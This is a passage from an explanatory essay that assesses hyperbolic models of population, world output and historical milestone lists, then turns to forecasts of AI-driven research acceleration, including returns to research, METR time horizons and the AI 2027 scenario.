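The comparison gives less support to the exact equation. Kremer set the strength of the feedback so that the Old World would grow from its initial density to 4.85 people per square kilometre. The equation then predicted almost no change in Australia and Tasmania, which is about right, but only 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimated number. Fitting the Old World also required feedback more than six times as strong as in the worldwide data. Kremer attributes part of the mismatch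 to poor figures for 10,000 BC and to treating all land as equally good. Many laws in which more people produce more ideas would give much the same ranking, including laws with an ε so small that the singularity would be too distant to matter.

### Growth from combinations

A newer explanation starts with the inventions themselves. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling singularities in macroevolution*, which grew out of a preprint from the year before, treat new things as combinations of old ones. Ten inventions form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190. Counting combinations of every size, ten inventions allow 1,023 and twenty allow more than a million. If a fixed share of all these combinations succeeds each year, the number of inventions M follows

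dM/dt = c·(2^M − 1)

where c is a constant. The right-hand side rises faster than any power of M, so M reaches infinity at a finite date.

For world population, Bellina and colleagues count pairs of people rather than pairs of inventions. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is almost N²/2 when N is large, so growth in proportion to the number of pairs gives the same equation as Kremer's. But this mechanism is hard to believe, and Kremer's shared inventions are a better reason for the squared term. If two towns of equal size merge, the new town has roughly four times as many possible couples as either town had, but nobody would expect births to rise above the two towns' combined total.

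For output (K), the model assumes that dK/dt is proportional to K multiplied by population. Population has historically been proportional to the square root of output, so dK/dt is proportional to K^1.5 and ε is 0.5.

The most useful case is US patents, which have not grown hyperbolically. Every US patent carries codes for the technologies it combines. The number of patents has grown exponentially since about 1860, with no sign of a singularity, because the supply of codes grew only linearly for most of that time. At the 2020 level, the model implies about 821 new patents for each new code. Combining things produces hyperbolic growth only if the results quickly become ingredients for new combinations, and most patents don't open up a new field of technology.

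Bellina and colleagues also refitted the curves to recent data. The fits put the singularity at 2084 for population and 2048 for output, each with a statistical error of less than a year. These errors are a poor guide to how far the dates can be trusted, since von Foerster's date for population was 58 years earlier. They measure only how precisely the data determine the one number left to fit after the modeller has chosen the equation and made the curve pass through the latest figure. Even the refitted population curve grows too fast. At 8 billion people it adds about 120 million a year, while the real increase from 2020 to 2023 averaged about 75 million.

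### World output with chance built in

Output may measure a society's ability to innovate better than population does, since research takes money as well as people. Roodman therefore built a series for gross world product, the total output of all countries. It rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC (4 million people living on $400 a year each, at 1990 prices) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

Earlier researchers had fitted a smooth curve and treated each departure from it as an isolated error. History doesn't work like that, because a plague or a late invention affects everything that comes after. Roodman borrowed a kind of mathematics that financial economists use to price options, in which chance acts at every instant and its effects accumulate:

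growth rate = s·y^ε + δ + a random shock

Here y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ is a constant drift, such as the loss of old knowledge and equipment. Roodman chose the parameter values that make the recorded history most probable when each figure is predicted from the one before. Simulating the fitted equation produces alternative histories. In one, the economy explodes before 3000 BC, and in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000.

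The preferred estimate of ε is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Half of the simulations that start from 2019 output reach infinity by 2047. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Roodman and published a plain-language account of the work, gives a 95% range of 16 years either side. The probability that the explosion never happens is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, but this assumes the equation is right for all time, and nobody should be that confident in an equation about the world economy.

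Roodman tested how much the projected date of the explosion depends on the data. Raising or lowering the ancient figures by their full margin of uncertainty moves the date only to 2043 or 2050. Starting the series in one million BC gives 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the data after 1950 are yearly or by decade. The starting point affects the probability of an explosion far more than its date. With yearly data, the series from one million BC implies a 97.8% chance that our ancestors of that time would never have taken off, whereas a start in 10,000 BC makes an explosion almost certain.

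A harder test is to fit the equation only to the data before a given date and compare its forecast with the next figure. World output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each forecast took earlier growth into account. Since 1990, four figures in a row have been low relative to the forecasts. If the equation were right, the misses would scatter randomly. Roodman concludes that the nineteenth century broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the long-run pattern.

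The recent shortfall in growth greatly affects the projected date. The time left until the singularity is 1/(ε·g), so with ε = 0.55, a singularity in 2047 implies growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, 28 years earlier. World output actually grows by about 3% a year, which gives a wait of 61 years and, counting from 2026, a singularity near 2087. The 2047 date is earlier because it is based on the size of the economy, and the long-run fit associates an economy of this size with much faster growth than the world now has.

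In 2001, Johansen and Sornette had used population, output and long records of share prices to estimate a similar date for the singularity, 2052, give or take ten years. They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970 and interpreted the peak as the start of a change of regime. The closeness of 2047, 2048 and 2052 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the output series draw on overlapping sources and, for premodern times, on much the same population estimates.

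### How much the ancient figures can bear

Ben Garfinkel, who wrote the forum essay on which Roodman commented, disputed this evidence in 2020. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found very little support for the claim that the growth rate had been rising with the size of the economy for thousands of years before. The ancient figures are too speculative to establish this, and the pre-industrial data on their own show no clear hyperbolic trend.

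The population figures are rough estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas both Kremer and Roodman use, wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different compilations rarely disagree by more than 30%, but Roodman points out that the compilers copied and adjusted one another's work. One widely used database gives an uncertainty of 75% either way for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

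Ancient output is even harder to estimate. DeLong (1998), the source for Johansen and Sornette's output data, estimated early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. By this method, income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, whereas the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a slight fall, from $467 to $453. Roodman dropped DeLong's method and assumed that, before 1500, income rose and fell with population wherever Maddison had no figure. The early part of the output series is therefore mostly a population series with small adjustments. The assumption also makes average income fall during the fourteenth century, although the Black Death is thought to have left Europe's survivors better off.

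Kremer's table supports either a rise or a fall in the ancient population growth rate, depending on the dates chosen. Between 5000 BC and AD 1, population grew by an average of 0.071% a year. Between AD 1 and 1500, when there were far more people, it grew by 0.061%. Kremer reports a rise from 0.037% to 0.073% by starting in 10,000 BC and ending in 1600.

The fitted line is also far off for the distant past. For the 7 million people of 4000 BC, it predicts growth of about 0.004% a year, while the table gives 0.069%, almost 19 times as much. Kremer's test treats this as a tiny error because the gap is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Kremer defends measuring errors this way on the grounds that ancient growth was certainly very slow, even if nobody knows exactly how slow. That is a fair defence of the claim that growth was slow in ancient times and fast in modern ones, but the claim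 that it rose smoothly in between needs better evidence.

Bad data can hide a real trend as well as create a false one. As Kremer notes, an estimate that is too low for one century exaggerates the growth that follows, so random errors make small populations seem to grow quickly and weaken the measured link between population and growth. When long periods are given more weight, population has a statistically significant effect on growth in every sample that ends after 4000 BC. Garfinkel's criticism does not rule out hyperbolic growth before 1500, but it removes most of the reason for treating all ten thousand years of data as confirmation of it.

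### A smooth curve or a series of steps

A few exponential phases can produce the same broad acceleration. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of world output as a sum of exponentials, each with its own starting size and growth rate. The hunting economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 900 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years. The growth rate is steady within a phase and jumps when a faster-growing economy comes to dominate the total, as the machine economy did in the earlier example.

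Kremer's data offer some support for a jump. A statistical test for a break in 1800 finds none in the full sample, but finds one when the data stop in 1960, before population growth slowed. Kremer allows that research may have become more productive around 1800. The errors in Roodman's model are also consistent with a jump. Output was higher than the model predicted for a century as industry spread, then lower as growth settled down. The steady growth of recent decades is hard to reconcile with a hyperbola, but Hanson's model implies it.

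In the hyperbolic model, the growth rate should rise visibly in the years before the singularity date, but in Hanson's model it can stay near 3% until a new kind of economy, already growing unnoticed, becomes large enough to raise the overall rate. The move from hunting to farming sped up growth by a factor of almost 280, and the move to industry by a factor of 60. Another speedup in that range would make the economy double every 20 to 90 days.

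Forecasts made this way rely on two past jumps, which are very little evidence for the size or timing of a third. Replacing the hyperbola with steps also does not rule out extreme growth. Roodman observes that if the jumps continued, each new phase would be faster, and the sequence could also reach a singularity even though growth within each phase was exponential.

### The break around 1960

Growth stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century, whether or not it had been hyperbolic before. The growth rate of the world's population has fallen by more than half since 1968. The average number of children per woman fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, and its growth rate of about 3% a year shows no upward trend.

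Kremer's feedback works only if extra income leads to more people. For most of history it did, but richer parents eventually began to have fewer children. Parents with higher wages give up more income when they spend time raising children, and parents whose children need a long education tend to have fewer and invest more in each.

In a fuller version of Kremer's model, the acceleration itself causes this break. Population can grow only so fast, while technology in the model keeps accelerating. Eventually technology grows too fast for population to keep up, and income per person starts to rise instead of returning to ȳ. Once income passes a certain level, birth rates fall. Kremer published this in 1993, when population growth had already been falling for a quarter of a century, so the model counts as an explanation of the break rather than a successful forecast.

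From this point, technology in the model keeps speeding up for as long as population grows, unless ideas get harder to find. In that case, technology settles into growing at a rate proportional to population growth. The United Nations' 2024 projections have world population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If ideas get harder to find, progress in the model would therefore slow as population neared its peak, unless a larger share of people took up research or something else replaced the missing inventors.

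Defenders of hyperbolic models reply that the feedback has been interrupted but not refuted. More researchers still produce more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but higher output no longer leads to more people. Roodman adds that steady growth is harder to explain than hyperbolic growth. US income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, although population growth there fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Economic models yield constant growth mainly when economists build it in, by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. The last century may therefore be a pause, as has happened before. By Kremer's figures, world population did not grow between the years 200 and 400, and it shrank in the fourteenth century.

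The earlier pauses were different because plague and war killed people but left the feedback intact, so growth could resume when they ended. Kremer attributes the recent slowdown to rising income, and there is no obvious reason for families to become large again as they get richer. For growth to speed up again, the feedback would have to run through something other than births. The usual candidate is AI that can do research, because an economy could then turn output directly into more researchers.

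This reply defends the mechanism but not forecast dates such as 2026, 2047 and 2052, which all come from extending a curve as if the feedback had never been interrupted. If the feedback restarts, the time to the singularity will be 1/(ε·g) from that moment, using the new process's values of ε and g. If that process relies on AI researchers rather than human ones, its exponent ε could be very different, and it can't be measured from ancient population data.

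## Evidence from lists of historical milestones

Milestone series reach much further back than population and output figures. The compiler of a series picks the most important events in the history of life and humanity, dates them, and measures the gaps between them. The gaps tend to shorten towards the present, and in the two best-studied lists the pattern implies a singularity just before 2030.

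The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, working in Geneva, published one of these lists in 2002. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous by charting it in his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University, presented the other in 2003.

### From a list of events to a curve

To turn a list into a growth curve, take the gap between each event and the next, and divide one by it. This gives a rate in events per year. Then look for the values of k and t* that bring this formula closest to the rates:

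rate = k/(t* − t)

Here t is the date of the event that opens the gap and t* is the singularity date. Kurzweil had plotted the gaps. Panov took their reciprocals, and Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, did the same for both lists. For the Kurzweil–Modis list, the best-fitting values were k = 2.054 and t* = 2029.

The list dates the industrial revolution to 1775 and the next milestone, a cluster that includes modern physics, electricity and the car, to 1900. That is a gap of 125 years, or a rate of 0.008 events a year. The formula's rate for 1775 is 2.054 divided by the 254 years left until 2029, which is 0.0081. The table repeats the comparison for the last eleven thousand years, with the formula's rates converted back into gaps.

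| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to the next | Gap by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Wheel, writing, early empires | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1,201 |
| Decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Printing, discovery of the Americas | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
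| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | none yet | 17 |

The formula does about as well for the eighteen earlier events, which go back to the origin of the Milky Way.

Korotayev's results for the two lists are very similar. In the table, x is the number of years until the singularity date, and R² is the share of the variation in rates (on a logarithmic scale) that the curve accounts for.

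| | Kurzweil–Modis | Panov |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Life on Earth, 4 billion years ago |
| Last event | Internet and human genome, 1995 | Collapse of the communist bloc, 1991 |
| Fitted rate | 2.054/x^1.003 | 1.886/x^1.01 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |
| Singularity date | 2029 | 2027 |

Both powers of x are so close to 1 that Korotayev treats them as 1, so the rate of milestones obeys the hyperbolic equation with ε = 1. The total number of milestones grows much more slowly than their rate. The formula adds only four or five milestones each time the time left before 2029 shrinks by a factor of ten, though it still implies infinitely many before that date.

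Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, which is a mistake if the rate is measured over time. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev 2025), a republication of the analysis, reports an R² of only 0.28 for the best exponential fit. The mistake is easy to make because if every gap is about half as long as the last, the rate doubles with each event, and so grows exponentially when plotted against event number. Plotted against years, the same list is a hyperbola, because the events come faster and faster.

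Extending the formula past 1995 gives further milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026. Advances in neural networks around 2012 could be a candidate for the first, and later developments could be matched to the other dates, but a sceptic could reject every match because nobody specified in advance what would count as a milestone.

### How choosing the events can create the curve

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), a blog post, shows that spreading events evenly along a logarithmic timeline is enough to produce the pattern in Modis's data. Such a timeline gives equal space to the last 100 years, the last 1,000, the last 10,000 and so on. It is a natural choice for a historian who wants to cover billions of years on one page and still include the recent events that readers care about.

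Let the earliest event lie T years before the present, and let each later event be q times closer to the present than the one before. The number of years between event n and the present is then

u(n) = T/q^n

The gap to the next event is

u(n) − u(n+1) = u(n)·(1 − 1/q)

Every gap is the same fraction of the time between its opening event and the present. Dividing one by the gap gives

rate = [q/(q − 1)] / u(n)

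Since u(n) is the present date minus the date of the event, this equals k/(t* − t), where t* is the present and k = q/(q − 1). This is an exact hyperbola, and it results entirely from how the historian spaced the events.

If a historian chooses milestones that are each half as far from the present as the one before, then q = 2 and the derivation also gives k = 2. Korotayev's fit to the Kurzweil–Modis list has k = 2.054.

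Panov's own model has the same form. *Scaling law of the biological evolution* (Panov, 2005) supposes that great upheavals divide the history of life into phases, each shorter than the last by a constant factor, which Panov estimated at 2.67. If "the singularity date" replaces "the present" in the derivation, q is Panov's factor. Because a real law of history and a habit of historians would both produce this equation, fitting a curve to the list can't show which one is responsible.

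Modis's list began as 302 milestones from fifteen timelines, according to *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis 2012). Modis sorted them into time buckets of logarithmic width, looked for clusters, and gave each cluster an average date. Sufficiently old events could therefore share a cluster even if they were a few million years apart, while recent events fifty years apart could not. The averaging also moved some dates a long way. Modis's list places the extinction of the dinosaurs 54.6 million years ago, compared with 66 million years ago in Panov's.

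Memory may sort events in the same way without any buckets, a possibility the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber raised about his own list. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he measured the past in 80-year lifetimes, counting back from 2040. Modern humans spread from Africa 512 lifetimes before that date, the bow and arrow came at 256, agriculture at 128, writing at 64, and so on down to the personal computer at half a lifetime. The intervals halve by construction, so the list gives a rate of exactly 2/(2040 − t). Schmidhuber, who was born in 1963 and hoped to see 2040, warned readers that he might have picked out the pattern he wanted.

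Schmidhuber (2012) suggested that people and societies give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past, so that events between two and four lifetimes ago get about as much room as those between four and eight. He pointed out that the historians Kurzweil relied on were all contemporary, and imagined a colleague writing in 1525. Western printing had arrived around 1444, Columbus had reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation had followed after another 24. Continuing to halve the intervals would have put the end of history in 1540. Schmidhuber still left open whether the convergence was real or a by-product of memory.

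*The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay in The Technium by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, makes a stronger version of this objection. Kelly argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn Kurzweil's chart in 1800, it would have placed the singularity in 1800. That goes too far, because if Franklin had used today's list and stopped at his own time, the last few gaps between events would still have been hundreds of years long. Kelly is right only if Franklin would have chosen different events, including several from the late eighteenth century that have since dropped out of the textbooks. This seems likely, but it is a claim about historians that someone could check against old chronologies.

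In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated when the acceleration of history would reach its limit. Korotayev reports that one version of the calculation gave 1921, twelve years ahead, as the memory explanation would predict. The other version gave 2025, which was 116 years ahead and does not fit that explanation.

If selection were the only explanation, lists compiled around 2000 should give singularity dates around 2000, but Korotayev's dates are nearly thirty years later. This is probably because compilers hesitate to include events whose importance is still unclear. In both lists, the last gap begins in 1950 and lasts more than forty years, and a long last gap pushes the fitted date into the future.

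### Why an R² of 0.999 is weak evidence

The singularity date in these fits is chosen to maximize R², but dates decades away fit almost as well. For the same 26 rates from the Kurzweil–Modis list, the best-fitting date is 2029, with an R² of 0.9989. With the other two constants free to adjust, a date of 2000 gives 0.9986 and a date of 2100 gives 0.9984. A curve can therefore account for almost all the variation and still leave the date very uncertain. Even if the errors were independent, the usual 95% range would run from the early 2000s to the early 2070s.

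Moving the singularity by a century makes no visible difference to how well an event two million years ago fits the curve, so only the last few events help to fix the date. If Modis had left out the final milestone, which combines the Internet and the human genome, the best date would have been around 2005. Panov's list is just as sensitive to method. Panov calculated a singularity in 2004, and Korotayev later calculated one in 2027 from the same events.

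A further fault lies in how the two axes relate. The time remaining at any event is the sum of all the gaps still to come, plus the wait from the last event to the singularity date:

time remaining = this gap + all later gaps + final wait

The rate is one divided by the current gap between milestones, and the time remaining includes that gap. An unusually long gap therefore lowers the rate and lengthens the time remaining, which moves the point roughly along the curve. The rate multiplied by the time remaining, which should be constant under the formula, can never fall below 1. In the Kurzweil–Modis list, the current gap is always between a third and three-quarters of the time remaining, so the product is always between about 1.3 and 3.

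An error of a factor of two in either direction, which would be serious in most sciences, barely lowers R² here because the gaps range from 6 billion years to 45 years. If every rate missed the curve by that factor, R² would still be about 0.985. The hyperbola's R² of 0.999, compared with the exponential's 0.28, shows that the gaps shrink in rough proportion to the time remaining, but it cannot show that a law of nature made them shrink.

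The overlap between the axes can make the fit look so good only if the gaps between listed events shrink over many scales. Events spaced evenly, one every hundred million years, would give a constant rate and no hyperbola. The shrinking gaps could reflect the actual pace of history or the compiler's choice of which events to list.

### How independent the two lists were

Korotayev's main answer to such doubts is that Modis and Panov compiled their lists separately and got the same curve. He writes that he had serious reservations about how the milestones were chosen, described and dated, and began to take them seriously only when the two fits agreed. Modis and Panov did not know of each other's work, and Panov first read Modis's paper in 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. Their reference lists shared no sources. Modis used Western works in English, while 27 of Panov's 30 sources were in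 Russian, including 9 translations.

The lists also differ a good deal. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few match. For example, Modis includes the first flowering plants and the first orangutan, which Panov leaves out. Korotayev takes the close agreement between such different lists as a sign of a real regularity.

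This rules out copying and makes it unlikely that the curve depends on any one event. But the selection explanation also predicts that two compilers working independently, and choosing entirely different events, will both get a hyperbola with a date near the present if they spread their choices over every scale of the past. The mismatch between individual milestones can also be used as evidence against Korotayev. If history contained a definite series of great transitions at regularly shrinking intervals, two careful people looking for them should have found more of the same ones.

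The lists were less independent than they appear from their bibliographies. Both compilers were physicists working in the early 2000s, and both set out to cover billions of years with two or three dozen events. They also drew on a common scientific account of the past. Five of Panov's revolutions mark the start of standard divisions of geological time, such as the Mesozoic era and the Quaternary period, and geologists divide the recent past more finely partly because its rocks and fossils survive better. Korotayev also had to choose which of Panov's dates to use, since they differed slightly between the Russian and English versions. He used the Russian version because the English one cited the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which Modis had also consulted. Where Panov gave a range, Korotayev took the middle.

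Modis criticizes his own data more bluntly than most of his critics do. He counts only twelve of the fifteen timelines as independent. One reached him without dates, so he supplied them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Both relied heavily on the twelve independent timelines. One of the weaker sources was an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" both covered the whole period and came with dates.

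Data that nobody had selected for importance would provide better independent support. Korotayev offers the 1960 population formula, which has the same shape and almost the same singularity date as the curve fitted to Panov's list. He attributes the match to Kremer's mechanism, which would make the rate of milestones proportional to population. He cites Alexey Fomin's calculations that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the gaps between revolutions shrank by about the same factor.

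Fomin's two factors agree because the two curves have the same shape and nearly the same date, so their agreement is not a second coincidence. If population is proportional to 1/(2027 − t), it grows 2.7-fold whenever the time left until 2027 shrinks 2.7-fold, whatever events the historian has chosen. Korotayev himself attributes much of the agreement between the dates to chance. The mechanism could at most explain the human part of the list, because there were no inventors during the earlier history of life.

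### An approaching singularity or a turning point

Kurzweil and Korotayev agree that the milestones show a real acceleration, but they disagree about what follows from it. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil forecast a technological singularity in 2045. Kevin Drum (2005), in a *Washington Monthly* post, extended Kurzweil's milestone chart, which stopped about thirty years earlier, to the previous month. He found that inventions as important as the computer should be arriving about a week apart. In response, Kurzweil explained that he had not obtained the 2045 date by extending the chart.

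Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a chart whose time axis is logarithmic and counts back from the present. He had a point, because the gap between milestones on such a chart is roughly a fixed fraction of the time before the present, so it becomes arbitrarily short close to the present. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, adds that these charts show only that change has accelerated in the past. If so, they do not support 2045 or any other date for the singularity. He bases his forecast on trends in computing and brain research, and describes the singularity as finite, comparing it to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which it is hard to see.

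Modis thinks the same milestones point to a slowdown. In his view, every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. By the time an S-curve differs from an exponential by 15%, it has reached 13% of its ceiling and can still grow about sevenfold. He argues from US oil production, transistor counts and world population that growth big enough to transform society has usually reached at least 7% of its ceiling, so it can continue by at most a factor of 14. That upper limit depends on three examples and on a ceiling that nobody knows in advance. Modis also judged that Internet use in the United States had levelled off at 72% of the population, but it has since passed 90%.

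An S-curve fits the milestones slightly better than an exponential rise from one event to the next, though Modis calls this a weak argument. In the exponential version, new milestones were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 they would have come every six days. In the S-curve version, the rate of change peaked in the mid-1990s, and the next milestones fall in 2033, 2078 and 2146. Modis preferred the S-curve partly because no obvious new milestone had appeared by 2012, but that was too early to tell, since it can take years for people to see which events mattered.

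Modis ends by wondering whether the acceleration is real. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the Internet, but Modis doubted that people a thousand years from now would have heard of either. He conceded that fading memory "by itself would suffice" to explain the apparent acceleration.

Korotayev accepts that the pace of change has followed a hyperbola but rejects the idea that it will end in a singularity. He interprets a predicted singularity date such as 2029 as a sign of an inflection point, after which change slows down. He points to world population, which stopped following a hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before the date at which the formula gives an infinite population. He also cites studies of slowing innovation and economic growth as signs that the wider acceleration is weakening. The physicist David LePoire, whom he cites,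 attributes the slowdown to more expensive energy, fewer fundamental discoveries in physics and the cost of protecting the environment. Akop Nazaretyan, another scholar of "Big History", which treats the cosmos, life and humanity as one story, disagrees and expects a profound transition around the middle of this century.

The precedent is a good reason not to take the infinity literally, but it is a poor guide to timing. If the slowdown began around 1970, the inflection came decades before 2029, and the formula gives only a latest date for it. The milestones themselves don't show a slowdown, since the last gap in Panov's list, from 1950 to 1991, is almost exactly as long as the fitted curve requires. Korotayev's case for an inflection therefore depends on population, output and innovation data, and most of the studies he cites are older than the recent surge in AI.

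Scholars who work on these lists disagree about what they show. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire describe a book they edited in 2020 whose contributors variously see an approaching technological singularity, an S-curve with a ceiling, or no pattern.

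## Hyperbolic curves in forecasts of AI progress

AI that does research could restart the feedback that stopped when richer parents began to have fewer children. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to grow up and train, however rich the world becomes, but anyone with a trained model and a spare computer can start another copy in minutes.

Better software can add AI researchers without more machines. If programmers find a way to run a model with half the computation, the same computers can run twice as many copies, and those copies can look for the next saving. Whether this loop produces hyperbolic growth depends on how quickly the savings get harder to find.

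### The condition for a hyperbola

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research work that a fixed stock of computers can do with it, and let R be the research effort. Leaving out a constant that sets the pace, economists often write progress as

dA/dt = A^φ·R^λ

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. It is higher if earlier discoveries provide better tools, and lower if they use up the easy ideas. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice they duplicate each other's work, so λ is probably below 1.

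While humans do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does all of it, R is proportional to A, and replacing R with A gives

dA/dt = A^(φ+λ)

This is the general growth equation with ε = φ + λ − 1. Growth is therefore hyperbolic if φ + λ exceeds 1 and exponential if it equals 1. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as software improves.

φ and λ are hard to measure separately, so researchers usually estimate the ratio r = λ/(1 − φ), known as the return to research. This is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once. When φ < 1, r > 1 is equivalent to φ + λ > 1. If r = 2, one doubling of the AI workforce leads to two doublings of efficiency, which double the workforce twice more. The gains shrink toward zero if r = 0.5, because one doubling leads to half a doubling, then a quarter, and so on.

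Solving for ε gives ε = λ·(1 − 1/r), so growth is barely hyperbolic when r is only slightly above 1. The table assumes λ = 0.6.

| Return to research (r) | Growth exponent (ε) | Each doubling, compared with the last | All remaining doublings, as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.9 | takes 87% longer | no finite total |
| 1.0 | 0 | takes the same time | no finite total |
| 1.2 | 0.1 | takes 7% less time | 15 |
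| 3.6 | 0.43 | takes 26% less time | 4 |

### Estimates of the return to research

The values of r in the table cover the range that Davidson and Houlden consider plausible in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their central estimate is 1.2. Their work builds on an earlier paper by Eth and Davidson (2025), who argued that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI takes over AI research.

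Both papers rely heavily on historical estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who compared the growth of research effort in several fields of software with the efficiency gains that followed. They found an r of about 0.8 for a leading chess program and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for vision. They raise it because better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lower it because some of the past gains came from researchers having more computing power for their experiments every year.

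If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, the chance that it exceeds 1 is about 58%, so the evidence only slightly favours a hyperbola. Li and colleagues used an ε of 0.39 to illustrate their mathematics, which would require an r of at least 1.6 even if AI researchers never duplicated each other's work.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates depend on r, on the initial speed-up to research from automation, and on how far software is from its limits. An explosion in this model can be dramatic without approaching infinity. It can also be large when r is below 1, because a big enough initial speed-up takes time to fade.

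The main weakness of these estimates is that they describe human researchers improving software other than AI. Nobody has yet observed AI systems exhausting the easy ideas in AI research.

### METR's time horizons

To predict when AI will reach a milestone, forecasters usually extrapolate a measure of what AI systems can do. The most widely used measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and measures or estimates how long each would take a skilled person. Analysts then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the length of the task, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%.

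GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, and the model usually works several times faster. The tasks also have clearer instructions than most jobs, and they are scored automatically.

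In March 2025, METR reported that the best models' time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 revision, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
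| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is shorter for more recent models, which could result from either hyperbolic growth or a single change of pace. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 has a 95% range of 107 to 161 days, and changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by a fifth. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

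The measurements have become less precise as models have improved. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, already had a measured horizon of about 12 hours. But it could do nearly all the tasks in the suite, so the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

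METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities continue to grow exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier plot, close to the 131 days METR calculated for models since 2023.

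The doubling time of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no human completed. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version, while a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The analysis could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, their times would understate the difficulty of long tasks, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

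### Doublings that shrink by a tenth

The best-known forecast to extend METR's data with a hyperbola is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might become superintelligent in 2027. None of its authors thought 2027 was the median date, but they considered it plausible and supported it with simulations that estimate when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. A superhuman coder is an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a human.

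One of the two simulation methods starts with a 15-minute horizon at a stricter success rate of 80%, and its first doubling takes 4.5 months. It runs until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks a superhuman coder would need. Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half of work, and Eli Lifland chose ten years. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

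"Superexponential" only means faster than exponential, but the 10% rule specifies a hyperbola. Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last. Setting this equal to 0.9 gives an ε of about 0.15. If the first doubling takes a time T, all the doublings together take

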